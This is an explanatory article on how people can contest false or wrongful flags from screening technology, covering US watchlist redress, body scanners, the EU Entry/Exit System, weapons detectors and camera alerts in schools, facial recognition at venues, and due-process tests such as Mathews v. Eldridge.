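Only 21 of the 289 people were false matches. The other 268 were on the list, and the government removed a third of them after they applied. Some removals may reflect a change in circumstances, such as breaking off contact with a suspect, rather than an original mistake. Even so, that removal rate is a strong reason to apply, since the form takes half an hour.

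American citizens and residents kept off a flight by the No Fly List can go on to two more stages. In the second stage, they can ask the government to confirm that they are on the list and to give its reasons where possible, and they can send evidence in reply. In the third, the head of TSA decides whether to keep them on the list, remove or downgrade them, or return the case to the Threat Screening Center. Nine people asked for reasons in the period GAO studied. By the end of it, one had been moved off the No Fly List and the other eight were still waiting.

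No overall deadline applies to these challenges. GAO recommended that the agencies set and monitor time limits, but by August 2025 they had fully carried out only one of its 24 recommendations. A lawsuit can speed up one step, because when the Threat Screening Center learns that an applicant has sued, its informal policy gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any update that might affect the person's status. A freedom of information request is unlikely to help, since agencies usually answer that they can neither confirm nor deny that the records exist.

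### What the courts have required

The second and third stages exist largely because of *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al* (2014), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon usually called *Latif v. Holder*. Airlines had refused to carry thirteen Americans, four of them veterans. All had applied for redress and received letters that didn't give their status or a reason. Ayman Latif, a former Marine stuck in Egypt, lost disability benefits of $899 a month because he couldn't fly home for medical assessments. Raymond Knaeble spent 12 days getting home from Colombia by way of Panama and Mexico.

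Even a traveller who took her case to an appeals court could not learn whether she was on the no-fly list. The government gave the court the full record in private and showed her only what she had submitted herself. Judge Anna Brown weighed the travellers' interests against the government's, following the usual American test, and held that the procedure violated the constitutional right to due process. The government then revised the programme.

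The revised redress process has so far survived legal challenge. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld it against some of the same plaintiffs, although the government had given them only partial reasons. The judge in *Mohamed v. Holder et al* declined to rule on the new process until the plaintiff had been through it, so a traveller who plans to sue is normally better off applying for redress first. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List* (2016) warns that the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep sensitive evidence out of court, can also stop plaintiffs from seeing evidence they need.

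The government could once also avoid a ruling by taking the plaintiff off the No Fly List and telling the court that nothing remained to decide. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that FBI agents had offered to help him off the list if he informed on members of his mosque. The government removed him in 2016, while his lawsuit was under way, and later declared that it would not relist him on the information it then had. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue. The government had to show that it could not reasonably be expected to repeat its conduct, and its declaration didn't rule out relisting Fikre if he did similar things in future.

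The Court did not decide whether the listing had been lawful, and Fikre's account remains an allegation. But the ruling has already helped a former airman, whose claim over his past listing was revived by another appeals court in August 2025, according to Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre*.

### Marks from a body scanner

When a scanner marks an area, an officer of the same sex pats it down and may swab the traveller's hands or clothes for explosives. The traveller can ask for a private room and bring a companion. In the US and Britain, travellers can usually decline the scanner, but are then searched more thoroughly by hand.

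Body scanner flags are often wrong. ProPublica reported in 2011 that a German trial had produced false alarms for 54% of passengers, with sweat and folds in clothing among the causes. Newer software produces fewer false alarms. For years, TSA officers had to press a button for male or female before each scan, so the software could mark a transgender traveller's body as an anomaly. TSA has since introduced software that doesn't require them to choose.

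GAO reported in 2022 that TSA had received more than 3,600 complaints of discrimination in a little over six years. It also found that TSA didn't collect the data on extra searches needed to tell whether its screening treated some groups worse. One traveller can't supply that data, but she can record the date, lane and marked area each time she is flagged. A list of eight trips with the same mark is much harder to dismiss than one complaint.

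Complaints go to the TSA Contact Center, and TSA also has an ombudsman for screening disputes. The redress programme also takes civil rights complaints about checkpoints, but a redress number won't prevent scanner flags, because the scanner doesn't identify the people it scans. In Britain, the first complaint goes to the airport, and a traveller who is disabled or wears a religious head covering may also have a claim under equality law.

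If an officer behaved abusively during the search, an American traveller may be able to sue the government. Several federal appeals courts have allowed claims for assault by screeners, starting with the decision in *Pellegrino v. TSA* (2019). Before suing, she must file a claim with the agency within two years.

### Errors in the EU's Entry/Exit System

The Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps for short-stay visitors from outside the EU. It records a face image, the passport details and every entry and exit, along with fingerprints for people who don't need a visa. It started in October 2025 and was in full use across 29 countries from 10 April 2026. Governments could still suspend parts of it at busy crossings for up to 150 days after that, until early September.

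The most likely serious error is a missing exit record. Visitors may stay 90 days in any 180, and the software calculates the days, so if nobody records a traveller's departure, she will appear to the border guard at her next arrival to have overstayed. EU law lets her rebut the presumption that she overstayed on the spot with credible evidence of where she was, such as boarding passes or a hotel bill from her home country. Visitors should therefore keep proof of each departure, particularly from the months when some crossings recorded only some travellers.

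She can also ask any participating country to send her a copy of her record, correct it or delete it. The country has 45 days to answer. If another country entered the data, the two authorities must arrange the correction between them, so she doesn't need to work out which is responsible. An authority that refuses must explain why in writing and tell her how to go to court or complain to the data protection regulator. An uncorrected record normally lasts three years, or five if it shows no exit.

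### Passenger data and the EU Court of Justice

European governments also flag air passengers from their booking records, without using cameras. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send these records, including itineraries, payment details and baggage, to a police unit in each country. Software compares the records with databases of wanted people and with criteria meant to pick out unknown suspects, such as an unusual route paid for in cash. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of this law, and the EU Court of Justice ruled on the challenge in June 2022 (case C-817/19).

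The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. A member of the unit must review every hit individually, using clear and objective criteria, before passing it to the authorities who might act on it, and the reviewer's conclusion takes precedence over the software's. The judges had good reason to require this, because in 2018 and 2019 reviewers rejected at least five of every six people the software picked out. Its precision before review was therefore at most about 17%.

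The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria, or their weights, without human intervention and review. A model that engineers train once and then freeze may fall outside this ban. But the judges also objected that it may be impossible to understand why such software flagged a person, which would leave her without an effective remedy. That objection applies equally to a frozen neural network.

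A flagged traveller must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work, so that she can decide whether to go to court. The authorities needn't reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine both the criteria and the evidence, and so must she, unless state security is at stake. Under the original American process in *Latif*, only the judge saw the evidence.

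### Speed, disclosure and independence

| Flag | Time to clear | What the traveller learns | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed face check | Minutes | That the match failed | An officer on the spot |
| Body scanner mark | Minutes, but it may recur every trip | The area marked | Screening staff, then the agency's complaints office |
| US watchlist match | No deadline | Usually neither status nor reasons | The agencies that run the list |
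| No Fly List, later stages | No deadline | Status, and reasons where possible | The head of TSA, then a court |
| Entry/Exit System error | At once with good evidence, otherwise 45 days | The record, and written reasons for a refusal | The border authority, then a regulator or court |
| EU passenger-data hit | Review comes before any action | How the criteria work, and more in court | A police unit, then a court |

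Speed matters most for a false match, and the quick routes handle those fairly well. Correcting a wrong watchlist entry requires an outsider who can see the file. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, learned in 2005 that she was on the No Fly List and sued the following year. The trial in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014) revealed that an FBI agent had misread the nomination form and ticked the wrong boxes. The government had conceded by then that she posed no threat, but a judge ordered it to correct her records only after eight years of litigation.

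## Challenging a flag at a stadium or other guarded entrance

A guard at a stadium gate can usually settle a weapon alert within a minute by looking in the visitor's bag. An alert about a face is harder to settle, because the visitor has to prove who she is. Proving who she is doesn't help if the venue has banned her and the camera has recognised her correctly.

### Walk-through detectors

Evolv Express is a walk-through detector, common in American schools, hospitals and stadiums, that detects weapons by how they disturb a magnetic field. The operator chooses the sensitivity, and a higher setting catches smaller knives but also stops more people with umbrellas. Inside Global Tech quotes the FTC as calling the difference between these scanners and metal detectors "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detect only metal and harmless metal objects can set them off.

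In the summer of 2024, New York police tried the scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The 2,749 scans produced 118 false positives, a rate of 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The scans also found 12 knives, according to CBS News.

The police rate divides the false alarms by everyone scanned. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, looks much worse. If each knife came from a separate alert, the scanners raised 130 alerts and about 91% were false. Insurance Journal's *AI Weapons Scanners in NYC Subway Found Zero Guns in Month Test* (2024) reports that police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or pocket knives that riders are allowed to carry, so the share of false alerts may be higher. These figures don't show how many weapons the scanners missed, since finding out would require searching riders who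 set off no alert. The local news site Hell Gate reported that in an earlier trial at Jacobi Medical Center, a public hospital in the Bronx, about 85% of alerts were false and police officers carrying their own guns caused most of the rest.

Stadium operators have not published comparable counts. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* mentions high satisfaction among customers, including NFL stadiums, but satisfied operators may still search many harmless bags. At the subway's rate, a crowd of 50,000 would produce about 2,100 false alarms. Football fans carry fewer laptops than commuters, so the real number may be well below that.

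Most people flagged at an entrance can clear the flag by being searched. If the guard finds only an umbrella, the visitor walks in, and she isn't added to a watchlist that could get her flagged at the next venue. She can refuse the search, but the venue can then turn her away. American courts have been unsympathetic to fans who object to being searched at all. In *Johnston v. Tampa Sports Authority* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a season-ticket holder had consented to pat-downs by going to the gate when he knew about them. A complaint has better prospects if it concerns how the guard carried out the search, or if a wheelchair or prosthesis sets off the detector every time. A visitor who uses one can ask the venue in advance for a different check, and disability law may require the venue to agree.

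### The FTC's case against Evolv

In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of making false claims about its scanners. The company had advertised that the scanners detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut staffing costs by 70%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. The FTC alleged that they had missed a seven-inch knife that was then used in a school stabbing.

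Evolv agreed to a settlement, which the FTC submitted to a federal court in Massachusetts in its *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, and the court approved it. The order bars the company from making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms or how its product compares with metal detectors. It also let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. By Evolv's own count, 92% of its school customers stayed (*Evolv retains 92% of education clients post-FTC resolution*, 2025). Some were presumably satisfied, and others may not have wanted to buy and staff a replacement in the middle of a school year.

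The order gave stadiums and hospitals no right to cancel their contracts, and people the scanners wrongly flagged got no compensation. But if a venue answers a complaint by repeating that the scanner ignores harmless objects, the visitor can ask for the evidence, which the order now requires Evolv to have before making that claim.

### Cameras that look for guns

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that looks for guns in video from a customer's existing cameras. Its staff check what the software flags and either drop the alert or send it to the customer. Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland have used the system since 2023, on 9,500 cameras according to the state's inspector general for education.

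*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it passed on required a call to the police. So of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four needed police. A lawsuit against the company describes this as a false positive rate above 99%, which is an overstatement because some of the alerts concerned replica guns, which the software had good reason to flag. Still, a police officer who hears only that "the AI saw a gun" should know that nearly all such alerts don't require police.

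A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert for the opposite reason, alleging that its system failed to detect the gunman's pistol.

### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. The school district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes this sequence.

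| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety managers and a police department official review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, looking for "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Omnilert's staff made the first mistake by passing the image on. The second review corrected it within two minutes, which is about as well as human review can be expected to work. But the principal also received alerts, for information only. She opened the video from a text message and enlarged the picture on her phone, which the inspector general found could make a user overlook the cancellation text. According to The Banner, she noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

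Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department, so the department had the correct information before its officers set out, though evidently not where they could see it. The officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees, and handcuffed and searched them, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. Allen told a local television station, in an interview carried by KRDO, that he had wondered, "was I about to die?"

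The officers' search established that Allen had no gun, but it came too late to be a remedy. He didn't know that a camera had flagged him, so he couldn't dispute the flag. The object that would have cleared him was in his pocket, and reaching for it in front of armed officers could have got him shot. Someone in that position can only keep still and tell the officers what they will find.

The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the packet alone, and concluded that the software wasn't biased because it doesn't factor in race. That reasoning is weak because software can ignore race as an input and still make more mistakes with some groups. Only a test of errors by group would show whether this software does. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white teenagers, which no test of the software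 can answer.

On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in a Maryland court. They claim unlawful stops and searches, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has proper procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The court has not yet ruled.

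The cancellation is probably their best fact. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), an officer can rely on a bulletin from colleagues, but the stop is lawful only if those who issued the bulletin had reasonable suspicion. Here officials had already looked at the image and seen no weapon. An individual officer who trusted the dispatcher in good faith may still escape liability. Allen's three friends can also argue that no alert concerned them, and the US Supreme Court held in *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979) that standing near a suspect doesn't justify a search.

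Omnilert and Evolv both hold a designation under the SAFETY Act, according to The Kansas City Defender. The federal law limits the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism technology. A vendor may mention the designation to someone who complains, but the law covers claims that arise from an act of terrorism, so it shouldn't protect the company from a suit over a false alarm when there was no attack.

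Others in this situation should ask the school and the police separately for the alert image, the times of the alert and any cancellation, the list of recipients, the dispatch recording and the body-camera video. Deadlines for legal claims can be short. Maryland generally requires written notice of a claim against a local government within a year, and New York allows 90 days.

### Faces at the football

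The worst published figures for a football match come from the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where South Wales Police's system raised 2,470 alerts and 2,297 (93%) were wrong. The force blamed poor pictures from UEFA, Interpol and other partners. People still cite these figures in arguments about current systems, but they are out of date. Seven years later, the Metropolitan Police used newer software with a stricter setting and had ten false alerts among more than three million faces.

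Better software doesn't help much if police arrest people on the strength of an alert. Brasil de Fato reports that in April 2024, police at the final of the state championship in Sergipe, in north-eastern Brazil, arrested João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old personal trainer, because of a facial recognition error. Officers led him out of the stand in front of the crowd and released him once he had shown who he was. Within days, the state governor suspended police use of the system, a stronger response than any of the British cases has produced. This may be because so many people had watched the arrest. In Rio de Janeiro, seven of 11 people whom military police detained in 2019 on facial recognition matches were the wrong people.

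In Brazil, a federal law has required face scans for entry to stadiums with more than 20,000 seats since June 2025, according to Correio Braziliense's *O VAR do acesso ao estádio* (2025). The turnstiles check whether a face belongs to a ticket holder, so the usual error is to keep out a fan who has paid. That fan needs their ticket, an identity document and a member of staff who can let them in manually. Correcting the stored picture afterwards may be harder, since the company that holds it isn't always the one that sold the ticket. At the Maracanã in Rio, three companies work with the data.

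### The casino's "100% match"

On 17 September 2023, the facial recognition system at the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger, a truck driver, to a man the casino had banned months earlier for sleeping there. Security staff detained him and called the police. The officer, Richard Jager, said on his body-worn camera that Killinger might have a "doppelgänger", but also repeated that the software gave a 100% match, according to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*. Jager arrested Killinger, who spent hours in custody.

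CDLLife's *Trucker wrongly detained through casino's AI identification software now suing officer* reports that Killinger and the banned man differed considerably in height and weight. The software compared only their faces, but Jager could have compared their height and weight too. He had good reason to, because the alleged offence was trespass, and Killinger was trespassing only if he was the banned man. Someone in Killinger's position should ask staff for the record of the original ban, which may give the banned person's date of birth, height and signature.

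The casino settled with Killinger on undisclosed terms, so no court has ruled on its part in the arrest. His claim against Jager continues, and a federal judge has let him add the city as a defendant. An American city is liable for an officer's mistake only if the claimant can trace it to the city's own policy or to a failure to train its officers. The case against Reno depends on training, according to Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. Killinger's lawyers allege that Reno officers made thousands of unlawful arrests based on facial recognition matches.

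To prove a pattern he needs other cases, and he has asked for the names of 168 people whom the casino's system allegedly identified (Conneller, 2026, *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others*). The police files may be less help, because a Reno detective who concluded that Jager had jailed the wrong man testified that she had been ordered not to write a report about it, according to a news summary in the AI Incident Database.

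Killinger can now cite a ruling from Kentucky, where a federal judge refused on 6 November 2026 to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a facial recognition match. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The ruling doesn't bind a court in Nevada, and Jager will presumably say that he had the casino's word as well as the software's match, although the casino was relying on the software too.

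### When the match is right

In 2022 Madison Square Garden Entertainment, which runs the New York arena and Radio City Music Hall, began refusing entry to all lawyers from firms that were suing it. That November, guards at Radio City turned away Kelly Conlon, a New Jersey lawyer who had come to a Christmas show with her daughter's Girl Scout troop. Her firm was suing a restaurant in the company's group, but she said she had never worked on the case.

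The cameras had identified her correctly, and she was on the list for the reason the company gave, so asking for the threshold or a second look at the photographs would not have helped. The error was in the consequence, and she could only challenge the ban itself. The company argued that litigation creates an adversarial relationship. That is a fair reason to stop a lawyer on the case from talking to its staff, but a poor reason to bar her colleague from a Rockettes show.

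Contract law offers little help to a ticket holder who is turned away. In *Marrone v. Washington Jockey Club* (1913), a racecourse refused a ticket holder entry because it suspected him of drugging a horse. The US Supreme Court held that a ticket is only a contract, so the buyer can sue for breach but can't insist on going in. Ticket terms often let the venue cancel for a refund, which leaves the buyer almost nothing to sue for.

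Property law usually favours the owner too, although New Jersey is an exception. Its supreme court ruled in *Uston v. Resorts International* (1982) that a casino couldn't exclude a skilled card counter on its own authority, because owners who open their premises to the public must not exclude people unreasonably. Conlon might have done better if the show had been in New Jersey.

An old New York statute forbids theatres and concert halls to turn away an adult with a valid ticket, except for reasons such as disorderly behaviour. It doesn't cover sport. In November 2022, Larry Hutcher, a lawyer whose firm was on the list, won an injunction under the statute. The company had to admit the firm's lawyers to shows if they had tickets, though it could still refuse to sell them any. An appeals court lifted the injunction the following year because the statute provides for a penalty payment instead,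 of between $100 and $500, which a large venue can easily afford.

Anti-discrimination law protects people from exclusion on grounds such as race, religion or disability, but not for being a lawyer. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, suggested a less direct argument in January 2023, when she wrote to the company that its policy might discourage lawyers from taking on discrimination cases against it. A visitor who belongs to a protected group should look for evidence that the venue doesn't penalize other people for the same conduct.

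The biometric claim also failed. New York City forbids businesses to sell biometric data or otherwise profit from transactions in it. In *Gross v. Madison Square Garden Entertainment*, visitors argued that the company profited by using face scans to deter lawsuits. A federal judge dismissed the case in May 2024, ruling that using the data for one's own purposes is not a transaction in it. An Illinois venue would face more legal risk under that state's consent rule, whether or not the ban is fair.

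In Britain, a venue with a list like this would struggle to justify the face scans. Shops rely on a legal condition that allows the use of sensitive data to prevent unlawful acts, and working for a firm that is suing the venue is not an unlawful act. A football club with a list of violent supporters has a much better case. A supporter who disputes a club's ban can ask the club for its evidence and the ban's end date, then complain to the Independent Football Ombudsman. If a court imposed the ban, only a court can lift it early.

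## How much process a flagged person is owed

A football club decides for itself what hearing a banned supporter gets. An American who can't board a flight has a stronger position, because a court can decide whether the government's procedure is fair enough, as one did in *Latif*. The judge used a balancing test from a dispute over disability benefits. The same test is a good way to work out what a shop or a police force should do for someone a camera has flagged.

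### The three-factor balance

The US Constitution forbids the government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, which mostly means a fair procedure. The US Supreme Court set out the test for how much procedure is enough in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). In 1972 officials concluded from medical reports that Eldridge was no longer disabled. They told him why, let him reply in writing, and then stopped his benefits. He argued that they owed him a hearing first.

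The court weighed three things:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure produces a wrong decision, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the money and effort that the safeguards would take

In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court held that Eldridge was not owed a hearing before his disability benefits stopped. He would get back pay if he won a later hearing, so he stood to lose only the income in the meantime, although the wait could be more than a year. Doctors' reports were a fairly reliable basis for the decision. Earlier hearings would have been expensive, partly because the government would have had to keep paying people who went on to lose.

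The judges assessed the risk of error by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so a procedure can pass the test and still fail a particular person. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed. Whatever the balance, anyone who may suffer a serious loss must at least get "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it".

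### Names in liquor shops, faces on a flyer

The balance applies only if the government has taken something that the constitution protects. Two cases that closely resemble a shop watchlist show when that condition is met.

*Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971) reached the US Supreme Court after the police chief of Hartford, Wisconsin, put up a notice in every liquor shop in town forbidding anyone to sell or give Constantineau alcohol for a year. State law allowed this for people whose heavy drinking harmed their families or disturbed the peace, and made it a crime to supply them. Nobody had warned her or heard her side. The court struck the law down by six votes to three, because such an official label is a public disgrace and she had no chance to answer it. The dissenters thought Wisconsin's own courts should have considered the law first, but they didn't defend the procedure.

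The US Supreme Court case *Paul v. Davis* (1976) arose from a flyer that the police chiefs of Louisville, Kentucky, and the surrounding county sent to about 800 merchants before Christmas 1972. Its five pages of police photographs, headed "Active Shoplifters", included one of Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer. Police had arrested him for shoplifting the year before, but he had pleaded not guilty and had not been tried. A judge dismissed the charge soon after the flyer went out. Davis kept his job but got a warning from his supervisor, and he complained that he would now be afraid to go into shops.

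He lost by five votes to three. The majority held that damage to reputation alone takes away neither liberty nor property, so the police owed him no hearing. They conceded that the language in *Constantineau* was ambiguous, but distinguished the case because Constantineau had also lost a legal right, the right to buy alcohol like everyone else. American lawyers call the need to show such a loss as well as damage to reputation "stigma plus". Brennan objected that the police could now brand innocent people as criminals without a trial.

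If American police sent shops a gallery of suspected thieves today, the people in it could not demand a hearing merely because they were included. If a city then ordered the shops to turn them away, their position would be much closer to Constantineau's. The distinction makes little difference to the customer, who has to leave in either case.

### Which safeguards are worth having

The *Mathews* test doesn't bind private shops, British courts don't use it, and American courts judge a street stop mainly by the constitutional rules on searches and seizures. Its three questions are still useful for deciding which safeguards are worth the burden they impose.

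Being ejected from one supermarket is a small practical loss for most people, though a humiliating one. The loss is larger if other shops nearby use the same watchlist.

The risk of error is harder to estimate, because no operator publishes the share of alerts that end with staff ejecting an innocent person. Some invented figures show how much the cost of preventing a wrongful ejection depends on that share. Suppose staff spend an extra minute on each alert, comparing the customer with the picture and asking her about it, and that this costs 25p in wages and prevents half of all wrongful ejections. If one alert in 200 would otherwise lead to a wrongful ejection, the shop spends £100 to prevent each one, about what Sainsbury's has offered in vouchers to customers it wrongly ejected. If the rate is one in 5,000, which is what Facewatch's 99.98% accuracy figure implies for false matches alone,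 the shop spends £2,500.

A retailer could reasonably refuse to pay the higher price, but since it holds the records, it should first have to show that its error rate is that low. The total wage cost is modest either way. An extra minute on each of the 516,739 alerts that Facewatch sent in 2025 would have taken about 8,600 hours, or roughly the work of five people. Longer conversations at the door also expose staff to a greater risk of violence.

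A shop usually can't tell people when it adds them to its watchlist, because it often doesn't know their names, but it can tell them the first time an alert flags them. If the accusation is minor, staff could let the customer finish shopping while someone checks the entry, since the shop risks losing only some stock. That would be a bad idea with someone who had threatened a cashier with a knife.

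A police stop takes away a person's freedom, if only for minutes, and can end in handcuffs, so the private interest is much greater. Few of the Met's alerts are false, but asking people who they are is still worthwhile because it takes an officer very little effort. A wanted person may lie, so the officer also has to check the answer. A warning before the stop fails the test, because a wanted person would leave. Many people are on police lists because a judge issued a warrant, so they have already had some independent process. People whom police listed on intelligence alone have not, so an outside check of their entries is more valuable.

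| Safeguard | Shop ejection | Police stop |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the person with the picture again before acting | Worth it | Worth it |
| Ask a question that could clear the person | Worth it | Worth it, before any use of force if possible |
| Give the reason and a reference number | Worth it, once any danger has passed | Worth it, unless it would expose an investigation |
| Keep the alert if the person objects | Worth it | Worth it |
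| Suspend the entry during a review | Worth it for minor accusations | Not if a court has issued a warrant |
| Review by somebody who had no part in the flag | Worth it, within days | Worth it |
| Formal hearing beforehand, with witnesses | Not worth it | Not worth it |

### Why one case can hide the value of a fix

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron argued that the *Mathews* balancing test works badly when a computer makes the decisions. The test assumes that an extra safeguard, like a hearing, must be paid for again in every case. But when an expert finds a fault in the software and a programmer fixes it, every later decision benefits at almost no extra cost. A court that looks at one case therefore counts the expert's whole fee but only a tiny fraction of the benefit.

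Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, whose programmers had changed more than 900 rules while turning them into code. The system included a question about whether claimants were "beggars", which no law required. Because it kept no record of how it reached its decisions, a woman who got too little in food stamps could not find out whether a clerk had made a mistake or a programmer had invented a rule.

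The argument fits some camera errors well. If Rite Aid had removed the single Bronx picture that set off more than 1,000 alerts, that one correction would have spared many shoppers. The argument fits less well when a guard mistakes one customer for another and approaches the wrong person, because the software has no fault to fix and another guard may do the same next week.

Citron wanted automated systems to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step. She also wanted officials who review a computer's decision to learn about automation bias and explain in writing how far they relied on the computer. In the studies she cites, people trained about this bias checked automated suggestions more carefully. She called for independent experts to test each system before launch and again whenever policy changes.

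### One rule for police and shops

The constitutional guarantee in *Paul* restrains states and their officials. The majority noted that a private person who made the same accusation would have faced only a defamation claim. Brennan thought it proper to treat officials differently. A robber who ties up a householder commits a crime, but police officers who do it also abuse a power the state gave them. A shopkeeper has no such power. He owns the premises, and a customer he turns away can usually go to a competitor.

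A shared watchlist weakens that last point, because the competitor may use the same list. *Big Data and Due Process* (Crawford and Schultz, 2014) proposed rights against private companies modelled on those people have in court. Its concern was companies that use personal data to predict things about people, often without their knowledge. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Predictive Analytics Needs Due Process*, researchers thought that existing proposals, such as the White House's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, did not go far enough. An impartial decision-maker would matter in the case of Facewatch, because the company sets the standard for listing people, reviews the shops' reports and answers the complaints.

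William Page, a law teacher at Birmingham, writes on the law blog Inforrm about a British shopper who passes a police camera van on her way to a supermarket that also scans her face. If either wrongly flags her, her options depend on "who is behind the camera, not in front of it". Police may use facial recognition only for law enforcement. Shops may use it to prevent "unlawful acts", which include civil wrongs, and some have used it against people who broke house rules or whom they regarded as troublemakers. Page would limit everyone to law enforcement purposes, which he expects would make little difference to most retailers.

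That would give police and shops the same grounds for scanning, but not the same procedure for complaints. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, would go further and put shops, parks and leisure centres that use these tools for law enforcement under the same legal framework as the police. An independent body could compel information and seek injunctions. The government's plan for separate codes could still achieve much of this if both codes gave people the same basic rights.

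The answers to the *Mathews* questions differ by operator, so a corner shop doesn't have to run a tribunal. A shop with one camera and its own short list might owe a flagged person a reason and a second opinion from the owner. A vendor whose list covers thousands of shops can afford reviewers who had no part in the decision to list the person.

### Appeals that change one record

Critics argue that individual appeals give more work to people whom a system has already wronged, while the operator corrects one record and carries on as before. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes about AI systems and finds plenty of support for this. In Arkansas, where a formula had cut home care substantially for nearly half of recipients, officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted a wider audit. In Detroit, after a faulty face match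 led to a false accusation against a woman who was eight months pregnant, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work" and defended the technology, much as British retailers have done.

These were mostly well-publicised disputes, so they can't show how often appeals succeed, but they do show what helps. In Idaho, the state claimed that the formula behind its Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret, and an attack on the formula itself stalled. The claimants then made a due-process argument, that they had never had a meaningful chance to contest their cuts, and in 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula. But the dispute has lasted 14 years, and the state still hasn't fully carried out the order.

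Four of the disputes ended within a year, including the one over the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. In each, the harm was plain, people could trace it to one institution, and that institution had an easy alternative. A wrongful ejection often meets all three conditions. A shop's alternative is to go back to ordinary guards, as the East Dulwich Sainsbury's did for a time.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest decisions, in addition to rules for the whole system. It classifies such rights in two ways. The law can set exact steps, such as a reply within seven days, or only a general standard, such as a fair and prompt reply. It can also guarantee only a procedure, or add a substantive right, such as requiring a company to delete an accusation it can't support. A shopper would do best with exact steps and a substantive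 right, because a company can follow every step and still reject her complaint.

Groups could also share the work of contesting flags. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* includes a proposal for several forms of group right to contest AI systems. Black Londoners could then challenge a police force's threshold for flagging people together, without waiting for one of them to be wrongly stopped.

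### Accuracy or appeals

Better software protects everyone who walks past a camera, including people who would never complain. False alerts fell roughly twentyfold between versions of the police software, and no complaints procedure is likely to match that. Supporters of this view can also cite *Mathews*, in which the court judged procedures by how they work in most cases.

This argument is strong for false matches, but it doesn't apply to wrong entries, which better matching can't correct. Some of the best evidence about wrong entries comes from appeals, such as the American redress cases in which the government took about a third of the listed applicants off the terrorist watchlist, though perhaps not always because the listing was a mistake.

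Appeals are a poor measure of accuracy. In *Mathews*, the two sides calculated different reversal rates for the same benefits system: 58.6% when counting only certain appealed cases and 3.3% when counting all decisions. An operator may receive few complaints because it has made few mistakes or because it has told few people how to complain.

Abiri (2026) replies differently in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, arguing that people don't accept power just because its decisions are usually right. They also want reasons they can follow and a credible review. This is plausible for someone whom a guard escorts past her neighbours without explanation. But Abiri is concerned with whether people believe that power is rightful, and a polite procedure could persuade them to accept a system that makes many mistakes, so the system's accuracy needs to be checked separately from whether people accept it.

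### Uses that no appeal can fix

Some opponents of these cameras think that certain uses should not exist, so they don't want a better complaints procedure. An appeal does nothing for the thousands of people whom a camera scans without flagging. Offering appeals may even help an operator defend a practice it ought to stop. Abiri sees this limit in Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on posts. The Board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

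JUSTICE wants the law to let police and others use the technology only to prevent or detect serious harm, and never with methods that lack scientific validity. For the highest-risk uses, such as live facial recognition, an independent body would have to approve each deployment in advance.

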